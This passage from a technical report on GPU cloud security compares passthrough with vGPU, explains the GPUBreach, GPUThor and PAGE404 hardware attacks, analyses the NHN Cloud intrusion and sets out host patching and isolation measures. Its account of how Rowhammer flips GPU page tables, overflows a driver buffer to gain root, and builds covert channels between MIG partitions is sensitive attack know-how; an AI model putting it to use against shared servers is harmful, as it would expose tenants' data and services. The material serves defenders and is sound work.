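The main drawback of passthrough is that each guest needs a whole GPU. A virtual desktop provider that splits each GPU among four customers would need four times as many GPUs if it switched to passthrough. This doesn't matter to a company that rents eight GPUs to train a model, because it would not share them anyway.

Passthrough also makes servers harder to manage. NVIDIA says tools on the host cannot monitor a passed-through GPU, so the provider has to get performance data from the guest or from separate management hardware. On some hypervisors, including VMware's, an operator has to restart the host to switch a GPU between passthrough and vGPU. Denneman says a guest with several GPUs keeps the same ones until it shuts down, which can leave the provider with spare GPUs that don't form a usable set.

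The lack of live migration is a more serious problem for security. If a provider can't move running guests to another server, it may have to interrupt them to install a new host kernel, and customers in the middle of a long training run will object. DigitalOcean avoided this for CVE-2026-99312 with a live patch, which replaces faulty code in a running kernel. Live patching doesn't work for every flaw, so a provider that uses passthrough should have a plan for the others.

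Passthrough is still the better choice for customers who can make full use of a whole GPU. The host code is mostly general-purpose Linux code that many companies use and outsiders can read, and the guest sends it far fewer GPU-specific requests. The three KVM escapes show that open code can have serious flaws, but a vGPU host runs the same hypervisor and NVIDIA's manager as well.

Large clouds have used passthrough for years. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2016 that providers often dedicated a GPU to one virtual machine. Belkhiri and Dagenais name Google Cloud as an example but don't list which of its machines work this way. A provider may sell both whole GPUs and shares of them, so a customer who rents a whole GPU for security should ask whether vGPU guests run on the same server.

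## Attacks through hardware that tenants share

Three papers from 2026 describe attacks that start from the GPU's hardware rather than from a mistake in the Virtual GPU Manager, which NVIDIA can fix by changing the code. GPUBreach (May) and GPUThor (August) flip bits in the GPU's memory to take over the host's kernel. PAGE404 (October) changes no data, but it lets a tenant learn what a neighbour on the same GPU is doing, even after MIG has divided the chip between them. None of the papers shows a guest escaping from a virtual machine, so a provider has to work out from the details how far each attack would get against one.

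### How repeated accesses flip bits

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. To read one cell, the chip activates its whole row, which drains a little charge from the rows on either side. The chip restores lost charge by refreshing every row regularly, at least once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the type of memory on many NVIDIA cards. But if a program activates one row many thousands of times between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row may lose so much charge that its bit changes. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let an attacker change a bit without permission to write to its cell.

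Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary server memory for over a decade. A University of Toronto group first produced it on a discrete NVIDIA GPU in 2025 and used the resulting bit flips to make AI models less accurate. GPUBreach, by Lin and colleagues at the same university, targets the GPU's page tables, which translate a program's addresses into locations in GPU memory. The GPU keeps these tables in the same memory chips as users' data.

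A single bit flip can give a program control of one of its own page tables. Suppose an entry in a program's page table points to page 20 (10100 in binary). If the middle bit flips, the entry points to page 16 (10000). If page 16 holds another of the program's page tables, the program can edit that table like ordinary data and make its own addresses point anywhere in GPU memory, including to other users' data.

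An attacker has to control where the driver places page tables. Lin and colleagues first searched for weak cells, then steered the driver into placing one page table over a weak cell and another at the page the damaged entry would point to. They did this from an ordinary program without administrative rights, partly by timing their own memory allocations to detect when the driver created a new table.

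The attack was tested on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, with error correction turned off. It produced 34 bit flips in six banks of memory, nine of them in positions useful to an attacker. Finding each useful flip took about three hours, and the takeover then took 17 seconds on average.

With control of the GPU's memory, the attacking program could read and change the work of other programs on the card. It recovered the secret key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges by an NVIDIA encryption library. In another test, it changed one instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's standard mathematics library held in GPU memory. This cut the accuracy of five image recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while changing their speed by less than 7%. Checking a model's weights would not reveal the attack, because the damage was in the library.

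### From the GPU to the host's kernel

A GPU page table entry also records whether a page is in the GPU's memory or the server's. An attacker who can edit entries can therefore point the GPU at the server's memory. The IOMMU blocks most of these accesses, but it has to allow access to the buffers that NVIDIA's driver shares with the GPU.

One of these buffers is the queue in which the GSP leaves messages for the driver. A long message takes up several places in the queue, and its first part gives the number of parts. Lin and colleagues changed this number to indicate more parts than the driver's own buffer could hold. The driver copied the message without checking the number and overwrote pointers stored just after the buffer. This let the attacker write four bytes at a time to chosen kernel addresses, which was enough to give an ordinary program root access.

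The driver lacks the same kind of length check that NVIDIA has repeatedly had to add to the vGPU plugin, but here the false length comes from the GPU. Lin and colleagues read the driver's source code and found dozens of other places where it uses values from the GPU without checking them. Adding these checks would close this route to the host, although bits could still flip.

Besides the bit flip, the attack requires knowledge of the kernel's memory layout. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker could learn this in another way, citing earlier research. The GPU must be reset afterwards, but the host's kernel keeps running. The researchers repeated the host part of the attack on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, using simulated flips because they saw no real ones on those cards.

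The paper is about workstations and about containers that share a GPU. From such a container, the attack achieves a full escape even if the operator has turned on the IOMMU and installed a version of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit without known flaws. This supports Wiz's advice to isolate tenants with something stronger than a container.

### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

NVIDIA's existing defense against Rowhammer was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes a July 2025 notice in which the company said that ECC had been shown to mitigate the problem. On these cards, ECC seems to add one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one wrong bit in that group and detect two, but it may mistake three wrong bits for a single error and change a fourth bit that was correct. ECC also takes up about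 6% of the card's memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, so some cloud providers leave it off.

Early attacks on GPUs flipped too few bits to produce two or three errors in the same 16 bytes. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that flips far more. Memory chips detect rows that a program activates unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early, so attackers also activate decoy rows to evade this defence. The early attacks spent much of their time on decoys. The GPUThor attack activates the rows next to its target about 6.6 times as often as the 2025 attack did and still evades the defence.

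The researchers spent 24 hours on each of four banks per card, with ECC off:

| Card | Flips with the 2025 method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Two flips within 16 bytes | Three flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |

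They then repeated the test on the A6000 with ECC on. Across four banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it corrected wrongly without detecting the mistake.

The undetected error made it possible to reuse the GPUBreach attack and gain root access to the host with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the driver took about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs on the GPU, and a program could keep using a damaged page table until then. This delay was too short for the GPUBreach method but long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU was off.

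Lin and colleagues used the attack to gain root access with ECC on for only one of the four cards, the A6000, which they owned. The other three were cloud GPUs, and the provider did not let the team turn ECC on. One of these, the A5000, might well have been easier to attack, since it was the only card with triple flips in the first test. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly says that the attack gave root access on all four cards with ECC on.

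ECC is still worth having because it slows the attack. On the A6000, GPUThor could find a usable flip and take over the GPU's page tables in about a minute with ECC off, but the preparation took four days with ECC on. A provider that monitors its error counts has a reasonable chance of noticing an attack in that time, although the count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

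In August, OSG (2026) relayed NVIDIA's updated guidance to combine ECC with the IOMMU, monitor errors and unexpected resets, and review how tenants share GPUs. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. It does block the attack that uses detected errors, but the one undetected error led to root access despite the IOMMU. A driver update alone does not fully prevent GPUThor. The attack also has no CVE number, so a provider that relies on a vulnerability scanner could miss it.

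### What bit flips would mean for a virtual machine

GPUBreach reports no test in a virtual machine. GPUThor flipped bits in the memory of GPUs attached to virtual machines on cloud servers, and its timings suggest that it also took over those GPUs' page tables. However, it did not try to get from a guest to its host, and it carried out its attacks on ECC only on the researchers' own hardware.

Under passthrough, a hostile tenant would take over only the kernel of their own guest, because the attacked driver runs there. This could still matter to a customer that lets 50 employees run programs in one virtual machine, because any of them might be able to become the machine's administrator.

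Passthrough does expose the provider's card to lasting damage. After an error that ECC cannot repair, the GPU permanently replaces the affected row with a spare, and each bank has only eight spares. A ninth error makes the card eligible for replacement under warranty, and the A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. Lin and colleagues worry that dishonest owners could use this to get free replacements, but a tenant could do the same to a provider's card. Once a bank has no spares left, an attacker can trigger later errors in the same places even after a reset. The provider should therefore check a card's error records between tenants and confirm that ECC is still on, since a tenant who controls the driver may be able to turn it off.

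The outcome is harder to predict with vGPU because several guests keep data in the same memory chips and the host also runs an NVIDIA driver. GPUBreach would not work in its published form when several vGPUs take turns on a GPU. It relies on unified virtual memory, which moves data between the CPU and GPU automatically, and Lin and colleagues say this feature is unavailable there. However, NVIDIA did not design this current restriction as a defence against Rowhammer and could remove it. GPUThor's attack on ECC fills page tables differently, so it may not need the feature.

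If a guest corrupted a page table, two other protections might stop the attack. The GPU may check each translated address against the guest's share of memory, in which case a corrupted entry could give access only to the guest's own data. On GPUs with virtual functions, the IOMMU should also stop each guest's GPU accesses from reaching the message queue that the host's driver reads. An attacker might get around the IOMMU by first taking over the GSP, which has to use that queue. Neither paper includes tests of these protections or of this bypass.

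Denial of service is a more immediate concern, because the attacker doesn't have to control where the damage occurs. On the four cards in the GPUThor study, one unrepairable error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. If a guest with a vGPU can hammer its own share of memory, it could presumably stop the other guests' work too. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error an hour on the A6000. If each recovery took 18 minutes, a figure from a study of other GPUs, the server would be down for about five and a half hours a day. Newer server GPUs, starting with the A100, can usually limit the damage to the program that triggered the error.

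A vGPU server's exposure to Rowhammer depends on its memory. Lin and colleagues left vGPU and MIG out of the GPUBreach study because providers mainly use them on server GPUs with HBM, a different type of memory on which nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack. But vGPU also runs on GDDR6 cards such as the RTX 6000 Ada. GPUThor's patterns flipped no bits on that card, or on the A10, L4, L40 or A30. These cards may be safe, or they may have a different defence that nobody has learned to avoid yet. The 2025 method found only 22 flips on an A6000, and a better method found 57,247 a year later, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a card is safe.

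### Counters that MIG partitions share

NVIDIA's vGPU documentation (*Features*) describes MIG-backed vGPU as hardware-level partitioning with spatial isolation. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a part of NVIDIA's GH200 that MIG does not partition.

The GH200 joins a 72-core CPU and a GPU in one module, and the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly over a fast link. Reading the GPU's own memory is faster, so hardware counters count the GPU's accesses to each region of CPU memory. When a count reaches 256, the hardware notifies NVIDIA's driver, which moves the heavily used page into GPU memory.

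The whole GPU has only 256 counters. In a test of whether MIG divides them, a program in one partition read a page until its count was almost high enough to trigger a move. It then paused while a program in another partition read several hundred pages of its own. When the first program resumed and made the last few reads, its page often failed to move, because the second program's pages had taken over the counter and the count was lost. The results were much the same with MIG on and off.

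Two programs in separate partitions can use this as a covert channel, a way to pass information where the system is supposed to prevent it. To send a 1, the sender reads enough pages to displace the receiver's counter, and to send a 0 it does nothing. The receiver reads the bit by checking whether its own page moves. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% of them wrong, or 15,500 with about 5% wrong when the programs used two groups of counters at once.

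A second covert channel uses the host's NVIDIA driver, which the tenants shared because the tests ran in containers. When one tenant keeps the driver busy, another tenant's pages take longer to move. This channel reached about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but it worked in only about half of the runs.

At 8,500 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds to send, while a 10-gigabyte AI model would take about 109 days. A covert channel also needs a sender on the victim's side, so it is mainly useful to someone who already has malicious code in the victim's container but cannot send data out over the network.

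### What a neighbour could learn

A spy can also learn about a victim's program without the victim's help. Different programs keep the driver busy in different patterns, so Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured how long the spy's pages took to move while a victim worked in another partition, then trained classifiers to recognize the patterns. In a separate test, they monitored the counters instead of timing the page moves.

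| What the victim ran | What the spy measured | Number of possible answers | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU sample programs | Delays in the driver | 25 | About 94% |
| CPU benchmark programs | Delays in the driver | 25 | About 89% |
| Large language models | Delays in the driver | 20 | About 94% |
| GPU benchmark programs | Counters | 10 | About 95% |

The spy also estimated how much text a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens (words or parts of words). The test used just 20 prompts, and the model handled one request at a time. A busy commercial service handles many requests at once, which would make the length of each one much harder to estimate.

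The accuracy figures in the table are probably higher than a spy would achieve in a real cloud. The classifier chose from a short list of programs it had been trained on, on a server with little else running. When the researchers trained it on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, its accuracy in identifying language models fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 models. For the counter test, they also had to modify the victim programs to use ordinary CPU memory, because the counters track only that.

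The result for CPU programs is the most surprising, because the victim didn't have to use the GPU. The researchers attribute it to a lock on a process's memory map, which the driver must acquire before moving a page. But each process has its own lock, and the spy and the victim were separate processes, so this doesn't fully explain how one delayed the other. The victim's program may have slowed the driver in some other way, such as by competing for the CPU. If so, other kinds of shared servers may leak in a similar way.

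### NVIDIA's reply and the limits of MIG

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider PAGE404 a security issue, because the leak was coarse-grained and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. They replied that the attack does not require the spy and the victim to share a physical NVLink connection, and that tenants on servers with several GH200 modules can still delay each other through the driver.

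NVIDIA is right that most of the published leaks are coarse. Learning which model a neighbour runs is much less serious than reading that model's weights. The research includes a more precise version that could estimate, to within 5%, how often a victim used a region of memory, but most of the tests concern whole programs. NVIDIA's point about NVLink is weaker because it does not address the counters or the driver, where the leaks occur. If NVIDIA means that a provider should never put untrusted tenants on the same GH200, that is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's recommendation of MIG for multi-tenant services.

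Earlier studies also found leaks between MIG partitions. PAGE404 cites one that found a shared cache for address translations, and another that found some leakage between cache partitions that were meant to be separate. Monitoring may not help much, because tools that look for such attacks often rely on the GPU's performance counters. MIG gives each partition its own set of counters, so a tool in the victim's partition would probably not detect a spy in another.

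Virtual machines might partly protect tenants. If each tenant had a MIG-backed vGPU, the guests would have separate drivers and could no longer delay each other in a shared one. Their requests would still pass through the same Virtual GPU Manager, however, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues warn that the delays might occur there instead. They could not test this on the GH200, because NVIDIA does not support vGPU on servers with Arm processors. Even with separate drivers, the tenants would still share the counters unless NVIDIA reserved a group of them for each partition. Until it does, a provider whose customers need to keep their workloads secret should rent each GH200 to one customer at a time.

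## The NHN Cloud intrusion of November 2026

In December 2026, NHN Cloud, a subsidiary of the South Korean internet company NHN, announced that an intruder had exploited a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver at its data center in Gwangju. The company said it had also found malicious code on hypervisors that run customers' virtual machines. Most public evidence about attacks on shared GPUs comes from researchers testing machines they owned or rented.

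The site is South Korea's National AI Data Center, part of a government program to develop the country's AI industry. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center via Nvidia GPU Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the center opened in October 2023, serves about 200 institutions and commercial clients, and received NVIDIA B300 GPUs in August 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *NHN Cloud Recruits Users for National AI Data Center High-Performance Computing* lists companies, research institutions and universities among the center's intended users. An attacker there could therefore reach unreleased models and research data as well as ordinary business records.

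### What NHN Cloud reported

The first intrusion attempt took place at about 5:25 a.m. on Sunday, November 29, according to a report in the Korean newspaper Herald Business, *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026). NHN Cloud confirmed the breach on December 5 and published a customer notice the next day, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026). Herald Business dates the notice to December 7, but most other reports give December 6.

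The attacker may therefore have had about six days inside before NHN Cloud confirmed the breach, or less if the attempt at 5:25 a.m. failed and a later one succeeded. NHN Cloud has not said when the malicious code reached the hypervisors. That date matters more to customers than the date of the first attempt, because it is when their virtual machines became exposed.

The company said the attacker used the driver flaw to get into a container. Investigators later found malicious code on some hypervisors, and records showed that some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses.

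NHN Cloud's response gives a few more clues. The Paper's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口，韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026), from a Chinese news site, reports that the company took these steps:

- It blocked two outside addresses that the attacker had used.
- It shut down the programming interface of an operations management tool that it had confirmed was compromised.
- It cut the power to equipment that the attacker had used as a relay, and isolated it.
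- It revoked credentials that it suspected had leaked.

According to KBY Technologies, the company also installed security patches but did not name them. It reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), began notifying affected customers individually, and opened a channel for compensation claims. Korean rules allow 24 hours from discovery to make such a report, according to *Wielki włam hakerów do państwowego centrum. Tak się kończy brak aktualizacji sterowników* (2026), published by the Polish technology site Spider's Web.

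NHN Cloud said that it had not confirmed any leak of personal data. An attacker could have copied a model's weights, a company's source code and a university's unpublished results without making that statement false, because these are mostly not personal data. The reports differ on how much customers' content was exposed. The Paper describes the content of services on the affected virtual machines as at risk of exposure, while Faisal writes that it "had been exposed". The Paper's weaker wording is safer while the investigation continues.

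### What remains undisclosed

The first reports give no CVE number and no affected or fixed driver version. They do not identify the attacker, the malware, the number of customers affected or the privileges that the attacker needed. They also do not explain how NHN Cloud shared its GPUs. It could have used vGPU, passthrough, containers or a mixture.

The largest gap in the account is how the attacker moved from the container to the hypervisors. KBY Technologies cites two security news sites that had read the notice or reports of it. One noted that NHN Cloud did not explain this step, and the other noted that its source did not confirm that the attacker had crossed an isolation boundary.

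Some reports obscure this gap. TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* (2026), which carries a report from the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, says that the attacker used the driver flaw to enter the hypervisor and does not mention a container. The Paper mentions a container and says that the attacker went on to breach the hypervisor, which could suggest a single continuous exploit. Neither report adds technical evidence, so the difference probably comes from how the journalists summarized the same notice. TMTPost's headline places the flaw in the GPU itself, whereas NHN Cloud blamed driver software.

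It is also unclear whether a fix for the flaw already existed. The headline in Spider's Web attributes the intrusion to a failure to update drivers, but the article says that there are no confirmed details and reports the claim about old software only as rumor. The claim is plausible, because NVIDIA had fixed 98 display driver flaws two months earlier and a server without that update would have left an attacker many to choose from. But NHN Cloud's patches might have been for other software, and an attacker could have found a new flaw. Other providers need to know whether the flaw was new, because a new flaw would leave even an up-to-date server open to the same attack.

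NVIDIA could probably settle this, but the reports from December 6 and 7 quote neither NVIDIA nor KISA. They rely almost entirely on NHN Cloud's account, which the company gave while it was still investigating.

### Possible routes to the hypervisors

For now, any explanation of the attacker's route is inferred from how such systems usually work. NHN Cloud has not confirmed any of the possibilities discussed here.

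Even the attacker's first step is unclear. A GPU driver takes requests from programs on the same machine and does not normally accept connections from the internet, so an outsider would need another way to start running code there. The attacker might have rented a server, stolen a password or exploited a web service that used a GPU, or may have started in one container and used the driver flaw to enter another on the same server.

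What happened next depends mainly on where the container was running. It may have run directly on a server that also hosted customers' virtual machines. With KVM, the hypervisor is part of the host kernel, which those containers share. A flaw in the host's NVIDIA driver could then have given the attacker control of both. KBY Technologies suggests a similar route from container to host, and labels it as its own reading.

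A provider would have little reason to put one customer's container directly beside other customers' virtual machines, but it might well run its own software in containers there. The Paper describes the container environment as "internal". NHN Cloud said in a presentation from about 2022 that it based its service on OpenStack, open-source software for running a cloud. Operators often run OpenStack's components in containers. This route would also require NVIDIA's driver to be active on the host, which it would be if the server offered vGPUs, but not if the host had passed all its GPUs through to guests.

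A second possibility is that the attacker found credentials in the container, or a connection to the operations management tool, and used them to reach the hypervisors over the provider's internal network. The attacker would then have logged in much as an administrator does, without exploiting any flaw in the hypervisor, and would have needed the driver flaw only at the start of the intrusion.

The container may instead have been inside a guest. NHN Cloud's product page *Korea's only Titan-class GPU environment* lists both virtual machines and a managed Kubernetes service, and cloud providers commonly run customers' Kubernetes containers inside virtual machines. If the container was in a guest, the driver flaw would have given the attacker control of the guest's kernel at most. The attacker would have needed a second flaw, perhaps in the Virtual GPU Manager or KVM, to reach the hypervisor.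 Researchers had published an analysis of the KVM flaw CVE-2026-99312 only 11 days before the first intrusion attempt. The timing suggests a possible link, but no report connects that flaw to the intrusion, and it affects only AMD servers with nested virtualization turned on.

Finally, NHN Cloud may have used the word "driver" loosely. The best-known way out of a GPU container is the 2025 flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which is separate from the driver. According to The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025), the flaw also affected versions up to 25.3.0 of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs NVIDIA software on Kubernetes clusters. But NHN Cloud named a driver, and KBY Technologies notes that NHN Cloud did not link the breach to the toolkit.

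| Possible route (inference) | Was it a guest-to-host escape? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver flaw on a server shared by containers and guests | No, a container escape | The container ran on an infected server, and the host's kernel log shows driver errors before the malicious code appeared |
| Stolen credentials or the management tool | No | The container ran elsewhere, and login or tool records show commands sent to the hypervisors |
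| Driver flaw in a guest, then a second flaw | Yes | The container ran inside a guest, and the host shows crashes or malformed requests linked to that guest |
| Flaw in the Container Toolkit | No, unless a second flaw followed | An old toolkit version, and a malicious container image that attacked it |

The management route fits the reported facts best. NHN Cloud said it had confirmed that the operations tool was compromised, and it revoked credentials and isolated a relay. KBY Technologies and Faisal refer to more than one infected hypervisor, although The Paper mentions only one. If several were infected, that would suggest the attacker used the management tool, because a hypervisor exploit normally takes over one server at a time, while a management tool may have access to hundreds.

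Still, the evidence is not strong. Companies often revoke credentials as a precaution, and the attacker could have taken over a hypervisor first and found the management tool afterwards. Investigators could tell which came first from log entries with reliable timestamps. Some evidence may already be gone, because cutting the power to a machine erases its working memory. If the attacker's tools existed only there, investigators would need a copy of the memory made before the shutdown to recover them.

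### Why this is not a known vGPU escape

NHN Cloud has reported malicious code on hypervisors, which a vGPU escape could explain. The intrusion reportedly began in a container, but nobody has publicly established that the container was inside a guest, that the guest had a vGPU, or that the servers involved used vGPU software.

The reference to a "GPU driver" does not rule out vGPU either, because records such as GCVE's sometimes list flaws in the Virtual GPU Manager under display drivers. If NHN Cloud took its wording from such a record, the flaw could conceivably be in the manager. A CVE number would probably show whether it is. Until one is available, the most precise safe description is "a reported GPU driver exploit followed by a hypervisor compromise."

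The case still matters for virtual machine isolation, whichever route the attacker took. Someone who controls the hypervisor can normally read a guest's memory (including passwords and encryption keys in use), copy or alter its virtual disk, and redirect its network traffic. None of this requires a flaw in the guest's operating system, so even a customer who had installed every update would have been exposed.

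This makes the traffic from customers' virtual machines worrying but hard to interpret. The attacker might have used the hypervisor to plant malware inside the guests, or sent data from the host in a way that made it appear to come from them. Some of the connections could also have been harmless. NHN Cloud asked customers to search their records back to November 29 for the two addresses and offered to help analyze them. KBY Technologies cautions that a match would not prove data theft and that a clean search would not rule it out, since the attacker may have used other addresses. Records from a separate firewall are better evidence than logs kept inside an affected guest, which an attacker with control of the hypervisor could have edited.

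### Have attackers used GPU driver flaws against clouds?

NHN Cloud blamed the intrusion on an NVIDIA driver flaw, and may be the first cloud provider to publicly attribute an intrusion to one. The only comparable earlier evidence is CISA's listing of a RemoteFX flaw as exploited, which does not identify the victims.

NHN Cloud's account is reasonable but not conclusive evidence. A provider may prefer to blame a supplier's software rather than a stolen password or its own late update, and early accounts of an intrusion often change. But NHN Cloud named a specific supplier, and it must answer to KISA and to customers who may claim compensation. NVIDIA also has a reason to correct the account if it is wrong, because its shares fell about 2% after the news (National Business Daily, 2026).

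The earlier lack of reported attacks was weak evidence that none had happened. CISA recorded no known exploitation of CVE-2025-23284, a stack overflow in the Virtual GPU Manager, less than three days after NVIDIA published the flaw. Attackers had hardly had time to use it, and a provider would have had to notice an attack, trace it to the manager and report it before CISA could know. At Gwangju, the provider took about six days to confirm a breach that had left malicious code on its hypervisors and unusual traffic in its records. An attacker who only read guests' memory might have gone undetected for much longer.

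## Patching hosts and limiting the damage of an escape

When NVIDIA fixes a flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager, customers stay exposed until their provider installs the fix on the hosts that run their guests. Patching a whole cloud may take a week or two. During that time, and for flaws nobody has reported yet, the provider depends on other measures to limit what an attacker gains from an escape.

### From the bulletin to an updated host

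The provider first identifies which hosts are affected. NVIDIA maintains several vGPU branches at once, and for the May 2026 bulletin, AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists the manager as affected up to releases 20.0, 19.4 and 16.13. A host on 19.4 therefore needed either a later release on branch 19, which is usually less disruptive, or a fixed release on branch 20.

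NVIDIA may release a fix before it describes the flaw. *Updates by Release* lists "security updates" for releases 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3, with full details to follow in a bulletin once NVIDIA discloses the flaws. A provider that installs every release promptly may therefore be protected before a flaw becomes public. Waiting for a vulnerability scanner to detect the flaw may delay patching, since Tenable published its check for the May flaws three days after the patch.

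The provider then needs to get the package from NVIDIA, which distributes vGPU software through its Licensing Portal to customers who have bought it and offers others a 90-day trial. A contract problem can therefore delay a security fix. Menkovic reported in *vGPU for Citrix XenServer 8.4*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, finding nothing newer than 17.4 in the portal, although the Blackwell card in question needed release 19. The October 2025 fixes that heise listed were for branches 16, 18 and 19, so an operator limited to 17.4 would have had no fixed package to install.

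The provider also has to check the guest drivers, which the tenants control. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, a host on release 20 works with guest drivers from branches 20 and 19. With most older drivers, the vGPU fails to load and the tenant loses access to the GPU. Branch 20 guest drivers also fail on a branch 19 host, so the provider should update the host first.

Even an allowed combination of manager and guest driver versions can fail. NVIDIA's *17.0-17.3 Only* describes Windows guests with version 16 drivers that crashed on hosts with Tesla M10 cards after operators upgraded only the manager. NVIDIA fixed this in 17.4. New releases can also drop support for older hypervisors. Release 20.3 dropped two versions of Red Hat's OpenShift Virtualization, so some operators would have had to upgrade the hypervisor before installing the GPU fix.

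Then the provider has to empty the host. For VMware's hypervisor, NVIDIA tells operators to power off all the virtual machines and put the host in maintenance mode before installing the manager. Providers can avoid interrupting customers by first moving running guests to another host through live migration. The destination needs the same GPU type, error correction setting and arrangement of GPUs, including their NVLink connections. NVIDIA also disables migration for guests that use unified memory, debuggers or profilers. Guests with a large share of GPU memory take longer to move, and on Linux a busy guest may not move at all unless the operator allows a longer pause.

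Once the host is empty, the operator installs the new manager and restarts the server. Before letting customers back, the operator should confirm which version is running and start a test guest with a vGPU.

### An example with 120 hosts

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a provider has 120 identical hosts, six of them empty. Twenty of the other 114 have at least one guest that cannot migrate. Moving the guests off a host takes 40 minutes, and updating, restarting and testing it takes another 50. The provider moves guests only during a six-hour window at night.

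The provider updates the six empty hosts first and uses them for testing. In each later round, it moves the guests from six old hosts onto six updated ones, then updates the emptied hosts. A round takes 90 minutes, so the provider can update 24 hosts in four rounds in a night.

| Day | Work | Hosts still running guests on the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | NVIDIA publishes the bulletin | 114 |
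| 1 | Download the package and check guest drivers | 114 |
| 2 to 5 | Test on the empty hosts; on day 5, give a week's notice to customers whose guests cannot move | 114 |
| 6 | First night of migration | 90 |
| 7 | Second night | 66 |
| 8 | Third night | 42 |
| 9 | Fourth night | 20 |
| 12 | Stop the remaining guests and update their hosts together | 0 |

With three empty hosts instead of six, clearing the 94 movable hosts would take eight nights. With 12 empty hosts, it would take two nights, but the provider would still finish on day 12 because of the week's notice for guests that cannot move.

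The provider can reduce the risk sooner without buying anything. From day 5 it can place new customers only on updated hosts, which keeps newly signed-up attackers off the old ones. It could also give notice on day 1, though it would have to postpone if testing failed. If attackers were already using the flaw, the provider could stop every guest and update all 114 hosts at once, if its staff and tools could handle that many. Customers would lose about an hour of service instead of remaining exposed for up to 12 days.

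### Delays outside the provider's control

Some customers also wait for another company to approve the new version. Dassault Systèmes, for example, publishes notes on the drivers it has checked with its engineering software. Its *July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) is dated September 3, at least 34 days after the July bulletin, and describes vGPU 16.11 only as "compatible" with setups certified for 16.8 or 16.9. NVIDIA's next bulletin, 36 days after the note, required 16.12, so a customer who had waited for the note soon needed another update.

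Dassault Systèmes took less time after the January 2026 bulletin, certifying release 19.4 on February 10. That was at least 10 days after the bulletin and 98 days before NVIDIA listed the release as vulnerable in May. The certification dates don't show when customers installed the update. A provider whose customers depend on certified software should test security releases with them early, or agree with them in advance that urgent fixes can be installed without certification.

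The supplier that asked NVIDIA whether patching was mandatory on a financial customer's servers had no enterprise support licence, according to *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*. Dell, which made the servers, had told the supplier to contact NVIDIA. Every update also had to go through an offline transfer and a change-control process, so the supplier wanted to know the exact versions before scheduling any work.

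The post lists 11 servers. By AhnLab's list of fixed versions, three already had the fix, and seven ran older versions on branches where a fix was available. The last server ran version 575.57.08 and was probably vulnerable too, because the flaw affected both an older branch and a newer one. OSG (2026) lists only branches 595, 580 and 535 as affected on Linux, probably because NVIDIA had stopped issuing fixes for branch 575. If so, the supplier would have had to change branches to get the fix, which requires more testing than a small update.

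The post doesn't mention vGPU. A vGPU customer without a current contract would probably be worse off, because anyone can download NVIDIA's ordinary drivers, but downloading the vGPU manager requires an entitlement.

### Limiting what an escape can reach

#### One tenant per host

Giving each tenant a separate host does the most to protect other customers, because an attacker who escapes finds no one else's guests on the server. It also keeps leaks between MIG partitions, like those Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured, from reaching other customers, since all the partitions belong to the same tenant. A tenant who crashes the GPU interrupts only their own work.

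The provider itself is still at risk. A host may hold passwords or keys for the management network, and NHN Cloud having to revoke credentials after its intrusion shows why they should be few and narrowly limited. A firewall outside the host can block connections that a hypervisor has no reason to make. The provider should also reinstall the host before renting it to someone else, in case an attacker left something behind.

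This is expensive for customers who need only a quarter of a GPU. A cheaper option is to keep new or unverified accounts on separate hosts from established customers, though an attacker could get around this with a stolen customer account. The hypervisor's standard placement settings do not separate customers this way. By default, XenServer fills one GPU before using the next, while VMware vSphere spreads guests across GPUs. Spreading guests out reduces the number of neighbours on each GPU, but an attacker who takes over the host can still reach every guest on it.

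#### Confining the plugin process

Qian found the vGPU plugin running as root, but Linux can restrict even a root process. For example, SELinux can limit which files and network connections the plugin uses, and seccomp can block system calls it doesn't need. With good rules, an attacker inside the plugin could not simply open another guest's disk file or connect to the management network.

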